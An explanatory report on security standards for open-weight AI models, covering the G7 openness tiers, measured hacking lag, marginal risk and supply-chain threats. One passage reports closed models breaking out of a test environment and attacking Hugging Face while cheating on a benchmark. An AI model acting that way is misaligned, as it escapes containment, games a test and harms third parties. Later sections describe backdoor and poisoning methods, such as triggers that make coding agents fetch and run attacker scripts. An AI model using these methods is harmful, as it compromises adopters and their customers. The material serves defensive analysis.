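# Security standards for open-weight AI models and their international alignment

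## Open-weight models and the kinds of security standard

The developer of an open-weight AI model publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves, for anyone to download, run and modify. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets people use the model through a website or programming interface that the developer controls. Alibaba's Qwen, the DeepSeek models and Meta's Llama are open-weight, while Anthropic's Claude is closed. Most of the usual ways of keeping software safe, such as watching for abuse or withdrawing a faulty version, depend on the developer still controlling the product. Developers lose that control when they publish a model's weights, so governments and standards bodies have had to work out what they can ask for instead, and from whom.

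### What a downloader receives

A language model turns text into numbers, puts them through a long series of multiplications and additions, and produces a probability for each possible next fragment of text. The weights are the multipliers. A model with 27 billion weights takes up about 54 gigabytes if each weight is stored in two bytes. People usually download the weights from a model hub, a website that stores and distributes models. The best known is Hugging Face. The download also includes a configuration file that describes how the weights fit together, a table for cutting text into fragments, a description called a model card, a licence, and often some code.

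*AI openness*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, divides a model into code, documentation and data (which includes the weights). Developers can release or hold back each part separately, and most hold back the training data. None of the sixteen notable open releases that Mozilla examined in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the account of training data requested by the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the usual definition of open-source software.

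Running a model means loading the weights into a computer's memory and feeding it text. The weights do not change, and nothing needs to travel back to the developer. The other common operations all produce a new model:

- Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. It turns the original weights θ into θ + Δ, where Δ is often a tiny adjustment that still changes behaviour a good deal. Some people publish only Δ, as a small add-on file called an adapter.
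- Compressing, or quantisation, rounds each weight to one of a few allowed values so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. A weight w becomes roughly s × q, where q is a small whole number and s is a scale that a block of weights shares. With four bits per weight, q has sixteen possible values and the 54-gigabyte model shrinks to about 14. The compressed model behaves almost like the original, though not exactly.
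- Merging combines two models that descend from the same parent, in the simplest case by averaging them weight by weight: αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂, with α between 0 and 1. It needs no training at all, and the result has no single author.

Anyone can upload the product to a hub under a new name, so a statement such as "this model passed its safety tests" is incomplete without specifying which file it refers to.

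### The G7 Vision on AI Openness

Developers have used the word "open" for nearly every package described above, from bare weights under a restrictive licence to a complete release with data and code. On 29 May 2026, the digital and technology ministers of the G7 countries, meeting in Paris under the French presidency, approved the *Vision on AI Openness Opportunities and Shared Language* (2026), which was meant to end that confusion. The ministers conceded that the meaning of "open-weight" and "open source" AI "remains contested", and they wanted to discourage "open washing", which is advertising a model as more open than it is.

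They set out four tiers, from least to most open. In *Weights Available AI*, the developer releases the weights and the code needed to run them under a licence that restricts use, for instance by excluding commercial users or certain countries. *Open Weights AI* consists of the same files under an open-source licence, which lets anyone use, inspect, modify and share the model without restrictions. *Open Source AI* also includes the training code and training data, though a detailed description can replace any data that is legally or technically impossible to share. *Open Source AI with Open Data* must include all the training data, without that exception.

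The scheme is deliberately coarse, with tiers that the G7 ministers derive from five elements: use restrictions, weights, deployment code, training code and training data. The analyst firm RedMonk (2026) compares it with an earlier Linux Foundation scheme, the Model Openness Framework, which grades a project on around 17 components.

The negotiations over the G7 text took three months. According to the Open Source Initiative (2026), its staff helped draft the text and took part in the talks, online and in Paris. The text is nonetheless stricter on training data than the Initiative's own definition of open-source AI, which calls for information about the data. The ministers ask for the data itself and accept information only where sharing the data is impossible.

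Very few competitive models reach that level. When RedMonk applied the labels to its own sample of 68 models, 28 were closed, 20 were Weights Available, 20 were Open Weights, and none were in the two upper tiers. Some models outside the sample do reach those tiers. Mozilla cites a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code. The licence determines which of the two lower tiers a model falls into, so models released on the same day can be classed differently. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open-weight releases, lists two for 4 September 2026: K2-Horizon, under the standard open-source licence Apache 2.0, and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, under Z.ai's own licence. Whether GLM-5.3 counts as Open Weights depends on what that licence forbids.

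The ministers call their text a "non-binding reference", so a developer who ignores the labels breaks no rule. The tiers also measure access, which is a more basic limit on their use for security. A licence that forbids military use gives the developer grounds to sue, but it does not stop the model from running on a military computer. The two lower tiers are therefore equivalent with respect to misuse, and the everyday term "open-weight model" covers both. The upper tiers do help cautious users, because published training data lets outsiders look for planted material.

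### Safe to publish, safe to use

In their introduction, the G7 ministers list "dual-use concerns, security vulnerabilities and supply-chain risks" as matters to weigh against the benefits of openness. The list mixes two questions about different subjects, which different people have to answer.

One kind of security standard concerns whether a model is safe to publish. The worry is that strangers will use it to harm third parties. *AI openness* gives automated cyberattacks and intimate images made without consent as examples, and treats help with biological or chemical weapons as possible but uncertain, because the evidence is thin. The developer has to assess safety before release, perhaps with a government observing, and must consider both the published model and whatever a competent person could turn it into by fine-tuning. The OECD post recommends asking how much risk publication adds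 to what people can already do with closed models or a search engine. It also warns that this baseline gradually rises if each new release becomes the point of comparison for the next.

The other question is whether a given copy is safe to use. This is a question for the adopter, meaning the public body or company that runs the model or builds it into a product, and an unsafe copy would harm the adopter and its customers. Someone may have altered the developer's file before it reached the hub. The copy may contain a backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present) or code that attacks the computer that loads it. Even an unaltered copy may be easy to trick into leaking a customer's records. The adopter faces this question again with every download and update.

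Much of the argument about whether open-weight models are "secure" comes from people answering different questions, since a model can be safe to publish but unsafe to use, or the reverse. A very small model that could not help anyone do anything dangerous is safe to publish, but a copy containing malicious code is unsafe to use. A highly capable model may reach a hospital intact and work well there while a criminal elsewhere strips the safeguards from an identical copy. A cryptographic signature on the files helps the hospital confirm that its copy is genuine, but it does not stop the criminal. Safeguards that are hard to train away would hinder the criminal, but the hospital would still need a way to check its copy.

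### From guidance to law

People use the word "standard" almost as loosely as "open", for anything from a page of advice to a legal requirement. These differ in who can force whom to do what.

| Step | Who issues it | Who can compel what |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | A government agency, an industry group, or a forum such as the G7 | Nobody can compel anyone |
| Technical specification | A consortium, or a committee of a standards body | Nobody, until a buyer writes it into a contract and can then hold the supplier to it |
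| Formal standard | A recognised body such as ISO, IEC or ETSI, after consultation and a vote | Nobody, until a contract or a law refers to it |
| Certification | An independent body that has tested or audited against a standard | The certifier can demand evidence from an applicant and withdraw the certificate |
| Law | A legislature, or a regulator with delegated powers | The state can order disclosure, impose fines or bar a product, where its jurisdiction reaches |

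Documents do not have to go through the steps in order. A parliament can legislate without an existing standard, and many good specifications never become anything more. A large buyer can also give a document force. If a defence ministry buys only from suppliers who follow a piece of guidance, its suppliers will treat that guidance much like law.

A requirement also needs a way to show that a product meets it. This is called conformity assessment, and it includes tests, audits and declarations. The supplier can assess its own product and sign a statement, the customer can check the product, or an independent laboratory can assess it. Only independent assessment leads to certification in the strict sense, and accreditation bodies check that the laboratories are competent. For open-weight models, it is hard to decide what to assess. A certificate can cover one exact set of files, but it then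 lapses as soon as somebody fine-tunes or compresses them. It can instead cover the way an organisation develops or runs its models. This kind of certificate remains valid when the files change, but it gives an adopter less information about its particular copy.

Mutual recognition is an agreement between countries to accept each other's tests or certificates, so that suppliers do not have to prove the same thing twice. Under the Common Criteria arrangement, for example, more than thirty governments accept one another's security certificates for information technology products, up to a set level of scrutiny. Countries can do this without having the same rules, since a laboratory in the exporting country can test against the importing country's requirements, but they must trust each other's laboratories.

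The term "harmonised standard" causes confusion in international discussion because its meaning in EU law is much narrower than its ordinary one. It ordinarily means a standard that several countries have brought into line, but in EU law it means a European standard that CEN, CENELEC or ETSI has adopted at the European Commission's request in order to apply EU legislation. Products that follow such a standard can be presumed to conform with that legislation. An ISO standard used worldwide is not a harmonised standard in this sense unless it has gone through that procedure.

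### Who publishes the leading models

Any common standard would have to take into account that Chinese companies publish most of the leading open-weight models. Hugging Face published its latest review of its own platform, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Reynolds, 2026), on 30 November 2026. According to *Hugging Face最新报告* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news account of the review, Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi, DeepSeek and other Chinese models make up most of the platform's most popular open models. The leading open models match the scores of top closed models on some benchmarks after two to five months. In the autumn, Western developers released several well-received models, from Thinking Machines, Mistral, Meta, Nvidia and Reflection. The fastest-rising, Thinking Machines' Inkling-2-Mini, reached seventeenth place in the popularity ranking.

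The Chinese share of downloads depends on what one counts. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), the most careful public tally, follows about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face. Between November 2023 and March 2026 it counted 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models, 723 million of American models and 163 million of European models, which makes the Chinese share about 56%. For the last twelve months of that period, the share was about 62%. Hugging Face (2026) put the Chinese share of a year's downloads at 41% in March 2026. The gap probably comes from the choice of models, since *The ATOM Report* leaves out image generators and various small utility models. Alibaba's own numbers are far higher than either source suggests. The company told Fortune (2026) in August that its models had passed 3 billion downloads in six months, or about 500 million a month, whereas *The ATOM Report*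 counted 154 million for Alibaba's Qwen models in February. Growth, other hubs and a longer list of models could each account for part of the difference.

Models are also harder to sort by nationality than these totals suggest. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese report on Hugging Face's summer review, says that most of the open models with more than 100 billion weights that American organisations released in the first seven months of 2026 were fine-tuned, compressed or converted versions of Chinese ones. An adopter that allows only American models could therefore still end up running weights derived from a Chinese model.

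None of these figures measures deployment. Hugging Face records a download whenever any program requests a model file, so an automated test that fetches the same small model every night adds hundreds of downloads a year, while a bank that fetches a large model once and serves a million customers from its own machines adds one. This skews the totals heavily towards small models. According to 华尔街见闻, models with fewer than a billion weights make up 83% of all downloads where the size is known, and those above 100 billion make up 1%. The question of misuse arises mostly with the larger models.

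Chinese models also lead on other measures of open-weight use. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, Mozilla found that eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 were open-weight and that seven of those eight were Chinese. Among scientific papers that rely on a single family of models, *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that Chinese families accounted for 60.5% of open-weight use in 2026. However, researchers and OpenRouter's customers are not typical adopters, and neither count includes the models that ministries, hospitals and banks run on their own machines.

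## What changes when a model's weights are published

The developer of a closed model can read requests, block them or cut off the people who send them, because every request passes through machines it controls. Once a model's weights are published, others can run it on their own machines, where the developer can't do any of this.

### The controls a developer gives up

| Control | With a closed model | Once the weights are public |
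|---|---|---|
| Account checks | The developer decides who may sign up and can ban people | Anyone who has the files can run them |
| Usage monitoring | Software and staff look for signs of abuse in the requests | Requests stay on the user's own machine |
| Filters | Separate programs, called classifiers, block harmful requests and answers | Users decide whether to run a filter at all |
| Trained-in refusals | The model declines harmful requests, though a clever prompt sometimes gets round this | The refusals come with the files, but users can remove them |
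| Patches | The developer corrects the model once, for everybody | The developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to switch to it |
| Withdrawal | The developer turns the model off | A hub can delete its copy, but all the others keep working |

A company that hosts an open-weight model can still check accounts and filter requests, but a user it turns away can go to another host or run the model on a private computer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), therefore counts these controls as permanently lost once the weights are published.

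Monitoring has caught serious offenders. OpenAI told the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) that it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt several state-linked hacking groups that were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. OpenAI said this would have been impossible if the groups could have run those models on their own hardware. In *Geopolitical Considerations*, a chapter of its 2024 report on open weights, NTIA also inferred from the case that hostile states may use closed models even when open ones are available. The closed models were probably better at the time, so hostile states will have less reason to choose them as open-weight models catch up.

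The loss of control is permanent because weights are ordinary files. A copy works as well as the original, does not expire and never has to contact the developer. NTIA's *Background* chapter gives the example of the French company Mistral AI, which released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent. BitTorrent users pass pieces of a file directly to one another, so there is no central server from which anyone could delete the model. NTIA thought legal takedown requests might have some effect on very large or heavily used models, because these tend to run in commercial data centres, but such requests would not work against a model that fits on a laptop.

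Adopters benefit from the same permanence. A hospital that builds a service on a closed model has to adapt if the developer changes or retires it, whereas a downloaded copy of an open-weight model stays the same.

### Altered copies in circulation

A model's training to refuse harmful requests is the only safeguard that remains when its weights are published, and many users remove it. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) noted in a November update that people had fine-tuned numerous open-weight models to perform harmful tasks or to disable safeguards, and called the available countermeasures immature.

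In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 10a Labs (2026) searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026 whose makers had deliberately removed the refusals. It found 3,471 such models and 8,164 repackaged copies, usually compressed to run on ordinary computers. Including merged models and training datasets, there were 12,360 entries in total. About 89 new models with refusals removed appeared each month until November 2025, when an automated tool made removing refusals much easier, and about 338 appeared each month after that. Deleting an original does little to make the model unavailable, because repackaged copies remain under other people's accounts and on other hubs.

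These figures count web pages, which 10a Labs sorted with the help of GPT-5, and do not measure harm. About 41% of the entries are models with 3 to 8 billion weights, which are far weaker than the leading models. 10a Labs also found 1,643 applications built on stripped models on the code-sharing site GitHub. It classed a quarter of them as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous.

### How far open-weight models trail in hacking

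The damage someone can do with an altered copy depends on the underlying model's capabilities. In its July study, UK AISI compared the cyberattack capabilities of open-weight and closed models. It gave both the same tests, identified the earlier closed model that each open-weight model matched, and counted the months between their release dates.

One set of tests consisted of 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws, attacking websites, cryptography and reverse engineering, which means working out how a finished program functions. By UK AISI's rating, 18 tasks suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and 8 an expert. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. (Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.)

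The other tests took place on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks with planted weaknesses. UK AISI gave detailed results for one called The Last Ones, a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attacker starts with access to the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

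| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model for comparison | Lag | Cost, open against closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Similar to Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months | $6.12 against $15.17 per task |
| Short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Similar to Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months | $0.28 against $12.50 per task |
| The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Similar to Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months | $46 against $85 per run |
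| The Last Ones | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was 7 months older | More than 7 months | $1.19 per run |

GLM-5.2, from Z.ai, was the most capable open-weight model that UK AISI had tested. It matched Opus 4.6 on the short tasks at all four difficulty levels. On the range, it matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. The newest closed models were well ahead by then. GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Mythos 5 came close to finishing the range, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

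From these results, UK AISI estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The two estimates overlap, and the newer one rests mainly on a single model, so the study is better evidence that the lag is short than that it is shrinking. Later measurements also suggest a fairly steady gap of about half a year. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a separate index of hacking ability compiled by the research group Epoch AI, on which the best open-weight model was by then GLM-5.3. Epoch AI puts the average lag across all kinds of tasks at four months since January 2026, so open-weight models seem to trail further in hacking than in general ability.

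UK AISI thinks it probably understated the open-weight models' abilities slightly, because its staff made no special effort to get the best out of them, as a determined attacker would. The ranges also leave out things that would make an attack harder, such as staff who respond to the attack and alarms that go off when an intruder makes a mistake. These omissions make every model look more dangerous than it would be against a well-defended company, but they affect open-weight and closed models alike, so they should not distort the lag much. UK AISI also could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it lost track of a long plan. The results cover only hacking and do not measure how far open-weight models trail in biology.

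Safeguards barely got in the testers' way. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of the short tasks, but the refusals did not last.

The costs are based on the developers' advertised prices, and for the short tasks they cover only those that both models solved every time. They matter because an attacker can try more than once. If each run succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that succeeds one time in ten has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs. On a real network, failed runs might alert the defenders, which would lower that chance. Still, at $1.19 a run, nearly everyone can afford to improve their odds by making many attempts.

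### The time defenders have

UK AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time. When a closed model reaches a new level of hacking ability, defenders with access can use it to look for weaknesses in their own systems. Software makers then have to write patches, and thousands of organisations have to install them. If this takes longer than the lag, some systems will still be vulnerable when an open-weight model with the same ability appears.

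Defenders often have less time to prepare than the full lag. They can start only once they have access to the closed model, which may come after its announcement, and small organisations may never use it. Some attackers also act before the lag ends by misusing closed models. However, turning a newly published model into a working criminal operation takes time.

Open-weight models can become more dangerous even if their lag behind closed models stays the same. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen. The July study left open whether open-weight models would follow, but in December UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described the first open-weight model at that level. Moonshot AI had published its weights in November, five months after Mythos 5 came out. UK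 AISI compared the two models on three new ranges with stronger defences than the old ones, and concluded that the gap had broadly held while the hacking ability available to everyone had risen.

Closed models had advanced again by then. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on 2 December that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest range UK AISI had built. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, one will probably do the same in the first half of 2027. The British cyber security agency NCSC warned in December, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

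### Marginal risk and the NTIA report

None of these tests measures how much harm publication adds. An attacker without an open-weight model might do the same damage with a closed one, or with hacking tools that existed before either. Marginal risk is the difference:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes the weights − expected harm if the developer keeps them closed

Marginal risk is the risk that publishing a model's weights adds beyond the risk from everything else attackers can already use. A dangerous model can therefore have a low marginal risk if equally dangerous tools are easy to get.

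NTIA built its 2024 report on this idea. It counted a risk as marginal only if the risk passed three comparisons:

- It is greater with public weights than with a comparable closed model.
- It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from AI models below the report's threshold, for instance those with fewer than 10 billion weights.
- It comes from future releases, over and above the open-weight models that people can already download.

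NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* concluded that the government should not restrict the publication of weights "at this time". It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence, be ready to act, and keep the option of restricting certain classes of model later. NTIA's *FACT SHEET* (2024), released with the report on 30 July, limited the conclusion to "currently available systems".

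Those systems are long out of date, so the conclusion needs new support, which the 2026 measurements make harder to find for hacking. GLM-5.2 was about as skilled as the closed model Opus 4.6 at the short tasks, but only the developer of Opus can watch for hackers and ban them. The comparison with older technology has changed even more, because no search engine carries out a long attack by itself. In a joint test by UK AISI and CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, Moonshot AI's earlier model Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones in one run out of ten.

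The argument gets harder when a new model is compared with those already public. In the same test, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11, so publishing Kimi K3 added some capability to what was already available. A rival model of equal skill published a week later would have added almost nothing. The OECD's policy site warns about this rising baseline, and NTIA anticipated part of the problem when it wrote that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another.

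UK AISI measured what models can do in simulations, which is not enough to show that governments should now restrict publication. There is still no good count of successful real attacks that would have failed without an open-weight model. An American restriction would also achieve less than it would have in 2024, when NTIA wrote that many American open models were more advanced than most closed models from other countries. Chinese developers now publish most of the leading open-weight models.

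NTIA's advice to keep measuring has held up better than its conclusion about restrictions. But NTIA acknowledged that, unless research and monitoring improve, evidence that would justify limiting publication might appear only after somebody has released a model with the dangerous ability. A developer can still withdraw a closed model at that point, but cannot recall published weights.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

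Supporters of open weights argue that defenders need these models as much as attackers do, and they can cite an intrusion that Hugging Face found in its own systems in July 2026. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attack began with a malicious dataset that made one of its servers run hostile code. The intruder then collected credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. An AI agent system carried out the whole campaign in many thousands of small actions. The company found no sign of tampering with the public models on its site.

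Hugging Face's staff first tried to investigate the intrusion with closed models, which Fortune (2026) later identified as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. They had to submit large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. They reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials that the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoys within hours instead of the usual days. No attack data or credentials had to leave the company's network.

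Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* recounts how closed models from OpenAI broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Nvidia soon made the defenders' side of the incident its main argument for a new industry group in *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*.

The incident is strong evidence that keeping weights closed does not by itself prevent damage, and that a defender may need a model that no outside company can block. It is weaker evidence on whether developers should publish ever more capable models. The attack was an accident during a developer's own testing, so we can learn little from it about how criminals choose between open and closed models. Closed providers could also solve part of the problem by giving verified security teams a version that refuses less, although those teams would still have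 to send sensitive data to an outside company. GLM-5.2 was good at security work and ran entirely under its user's control, which made it useful to Hugging Face but also concerned UK AISI.

Hugging Face advised other organisations to choose and check a capable model they can run themselves before an incident happens. It added that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

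### The industry letter and its critics

On 24 July 2026, eight days after that disclosure, 25 companies and organisations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The Trump administration was then debating how to respond to Chinese open-weight models, and the signatories wanted to prevent restrictions. By 3 August, Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories. They included Google and OpenAI, which sell mostly closed models, but not Anthropic.

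Much of the letter is about economics. The signatories argue that open weights let small companies and public institutions use advanced AI without paying top prices, and keep customers from depending on one supplier. On security, they concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because the developer loses control and altered versions are hard to trace. They answer that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models, and that many outside researchers will find and fix more flaws than a few companies can. They also point out that closed models can fail or be breached, and that relying on a handful of them creates single points of failure.

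Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied three days later in a statement on the company's website. He agreed with much of the economic case and denied ever having sought a ban. He wrote that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese open-weight models would do nothing about misuse, because the people who misuse them are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He disputed the claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. In biology, for example, a sufficiently capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while producing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case.

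A similar argument applies to hacking, where speed matters as well as skill. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, has said that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Papadatos, of the non-profit SaferAI, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot adapt that fast. Both may be right about different defenders, since Hugging Face had engineers who could set up GLM-5.2 during an emergency and few hospitals have such staff.

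Companies on both sides of this dispute have money at stake. Axios observes that a company's position tends to follow its business. It points out that Nvidia sells more chips when there are more models to run, while Anthropic sells access to closed models. The Next Web reports that the White House has accused Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, which gives Anthropic a direct commercial grievance. These interests are a reason to check each side's claims, but they don't make either side wrong.

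The signatories and Amodei are closer on bans than the publicity suggested, and further apart on when a developer has to produce evidence. The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". Amodei wants mandatory tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and accepts that this would work only if China took part. Waiting for demonstrated harm suits open weights badly because developers can't recall them once published, though it is a reasonable rule for products that a company can recall. Testing before release is also difficult, because somebody has to decide which results should stop publication. *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), notes that developers have no commonly adopted standard for that decision, so one company can freely publish a model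 that another would consider too dangerous to release.

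## Tampered copies and hidden backdoors

An adopter that downloads an open-weight model relies on everyone who contributed to it, usually without knowing who they were. The developer trained it on text written by millions of people, and others may have fine-tuned, merged or compressed it before the adopter downloaded it. Any of these people could have changed how the model behaves, by accident or on purpose.

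### From training data to adopter

| Stage | What can go wrong | Would comparing the files with the developer's originals reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Someone plants text online that teaches the model a hidden behaviour | No, because the originals have the same fault |
| Developer | An employee alters the weights before release | No, for the same reason |
| Model hub | An impostor uploads an altered model under a similar name, or an intruder replaces files | Yes |
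| Repackager | Someone adds a backdoor or malicious code while compressing or fine-tuning the model, or weakens its safeguards by accident | Only partly, because honest repackagers change the files too |
| Adopter | Staff fine-tune the model on a poisoned dataset, or load it with flawed software | No, because the fault arises after the download |

Repackagers matter because so many people depend on them. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, a Microsoft study of backdoors in AI agents, point out that people who run agents on their own hardware often use a compressed, fine-tuned or merged copy from a hub instead of the original release. (An agent is a model connected to tools, so that it can run commands and edit files as well as write text.)

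Impersonating a developer takes little effort. In 2023 the company Mithril Security edited GPT-J-6B, an early open-weight model, so that it gave one chosen false answer. It uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under an account name that differed by one letter from that of the real developer, EleutherAI. Zeng and colleagues note that the edited model performed normally on standard benchmarks. Mithril did this as a public demonstration, but a criminal could have done the same without disclosing it.

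Repackagers can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Markovic (2026), in *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, reports that Microsoft and Nvidia warn this can happen when a model is fine-tuned, merged or compressed, even if it performs its tasks as well as before. Someone who compresses a model will normally check that it still answers well, but may not check that it still refuses harmful requests. An adopter that tests only accuracy could then deploy the model to customers without noticing that its safeguards are weaker.

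Adopters can also introduce a backdoor themselves by training a model on poisoned data. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) warns that poisoned datasets, like poisoned models, can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code.

### Files that run code

The crudest attack hides malicious code in the file that holds the model's weights, and the code runs when someone opens the file, before anyone uses the model. Many developers used to publish weights in pickle, the Python programming language's own format for saving data. A pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding an object in memory, and those instructions can start any program on the computer. Newer formats avoid this by storing only the numbers and a description of them.

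The software that reads a safer format can still have flaws. *2026-04-21 AI创业新闻* (2026), a Chinese technology news digest, described one in SGLang, a popular program for running language models. An attacker could hide commands in a model file in the GGUF format, which is often used for compressed models, and SGLang would run them. The flaw had a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, which rates what an attacker could do with it and doesn't show that anyone has exploited it.

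Computer security staff know this kind of attack well, and scanners can search a file for suspicious instructions. Such scanners cannot detect a backdoor in the weights, because the file contains only numbers, as it should, and the harm comes from what those numbers make the model do.

### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning means planting examples in a model's training data so that the model learns a behaviour the attacker chose. Developers collect much of this data from the public web, where anyone can post. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the data, which would make large models hard to poison because they train on so much text.

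Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, from UK AISI, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training text in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. One hundred documents were not enough, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Poisoning a fixed share of 0.1% of that text would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length.

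Gibberish is easy to teach a model, and it does an adopter little harm beyond a broken service. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) describes a more dangerous attempt, to make models run an attacker's code. The researchers trained three models of up to 4 billion weights on a web dataset in which 0.1% of the text was poisoned, then turned them into command-line agents with further training on unpoisoned data. When an agent saw a file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear naturally on one particular company's computers, it was supposed to download and run a script from the attacker's website.

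The largest model did so at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test prompts. An average success rate of only about 8% per attempt could produce that figure, but an agent in daily use would come across the path many times, and the attacker needs only one success. The poisoned models never issued the command on a separate set of ordinary command-line tasks, and they scored as well as clean models on standard benchmarks.

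The most effective poisoned documents looked ordinary and stated the rule as a fact, for example in a note about a software update. Documents that imitated a conversation with an agent worked far less well, at 3.2%. Developers who filter their data will have trouble catching plain technical notes, which contain little that a filter could detect.

Hu and colleagues also tried a trigger made of rare symbols, which succeeded on about 20% of prompts in the run they used for comparison. When they cut the number of poisoned documents to 2,500, it succeeded on 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. Souly's team got a much stronger effect with 250 documents, a tenth as many. The 250 figure is therefore a poor guide to how many documents an attacker would need to plant a harmful command in a finished product.

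An adopter also can't count on later training to remove a backdoor. The backdoor in the agents survived every stage of clean training. Souly and colleagues found that further clean training only slowly weakened another of their backdoors, which made a model switch from English to German.

### Backdoors added to a finished model

An attacker does not need to influence the original training. Anyone can download an open-weight model, add a backdoor and upload it again. In *How abliterated models can get you pwned*, published on 6 October 2026, the security company ProjectDiscovery set out to see how hard this was. ("Abliterated" models are those whose makers have removed the refusals, which the company considers the most popular reason to download altered weights.)

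It fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, and connected it to Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool. When a particular greeting appeared in a request, the model made the tool fetch and run a script that sent the project's credentials to a computer the company controlled. This happened in all 50 tests with the greeting, and the model behaved correctly in all 50 without it. The experiment cost less than $50. The model contained only the script's web address, so an attacker could change the script months later without touching the model.

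Fifty tests is a small number, since a model that failed on 5% of ordinary tasks would still have about an 8% chance of passing them all. But the demonstration showed that the attack works through a real tool and costs little. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada altered five open-weight models with different designs so that they inserted malicious code into particular software projects. An adopter that used such a model to write software could pass the malicious code on to its customers.

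Other researchers have confined their changes to a small part of the model. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *BadEngram*, attacked a new component that some models have for storing knowledge. It consists of large tables of learned values, which the model looks up according to the last few words and mixes into its calculations. In Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 176 billion weights, they changed only the 0.019% that control how those values enter the calculation. The altered model complied with harmful requests when a trigger was present and otherwise refused nearly all of them. They trained a separate version for each of two sets of harmful requests:

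| Test set | Harmful answers with the trigger | Harmful answers without it |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (115 requests) | 47.8% | 0.9% |
| AdvBench (50 requests) | 64.0% | 0.0% |

An integrity check that covered only the rest of the model would have missed the change. Fogel and colleagues wrote a program that checks all the relevant files against a list signed by the publisher, and it rejected the altered copy. However, the program would accept a model that already contained the backdoor when the publisher signed it.

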